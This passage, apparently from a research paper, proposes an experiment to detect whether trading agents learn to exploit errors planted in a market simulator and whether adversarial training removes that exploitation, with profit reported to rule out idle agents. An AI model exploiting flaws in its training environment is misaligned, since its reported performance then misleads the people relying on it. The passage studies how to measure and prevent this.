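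An agent can inherit a simulator's mistakes without seeking them out, so a positive measurement does not prove exploitation. To check, the researcher could plant a known error, such as an exaggerated response to large waiting orders, in one of two copies of the simulator. If ordinary agents place more of these orders only in the copy with the error, they have learned to exploit it. The researcher can then train agents against an adversary in the same two copies. If the adversary works, it should remove most of the difference in behavior, even for errors that its designers did not know about when they chose the model set.

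The experiment must also report profit in the stand-in market, because an agent that never trades would score a perfect zero for exploitation. Comparing that profit with that of an agent trained directly in the stand-in market would show how much the protection reduces profit.
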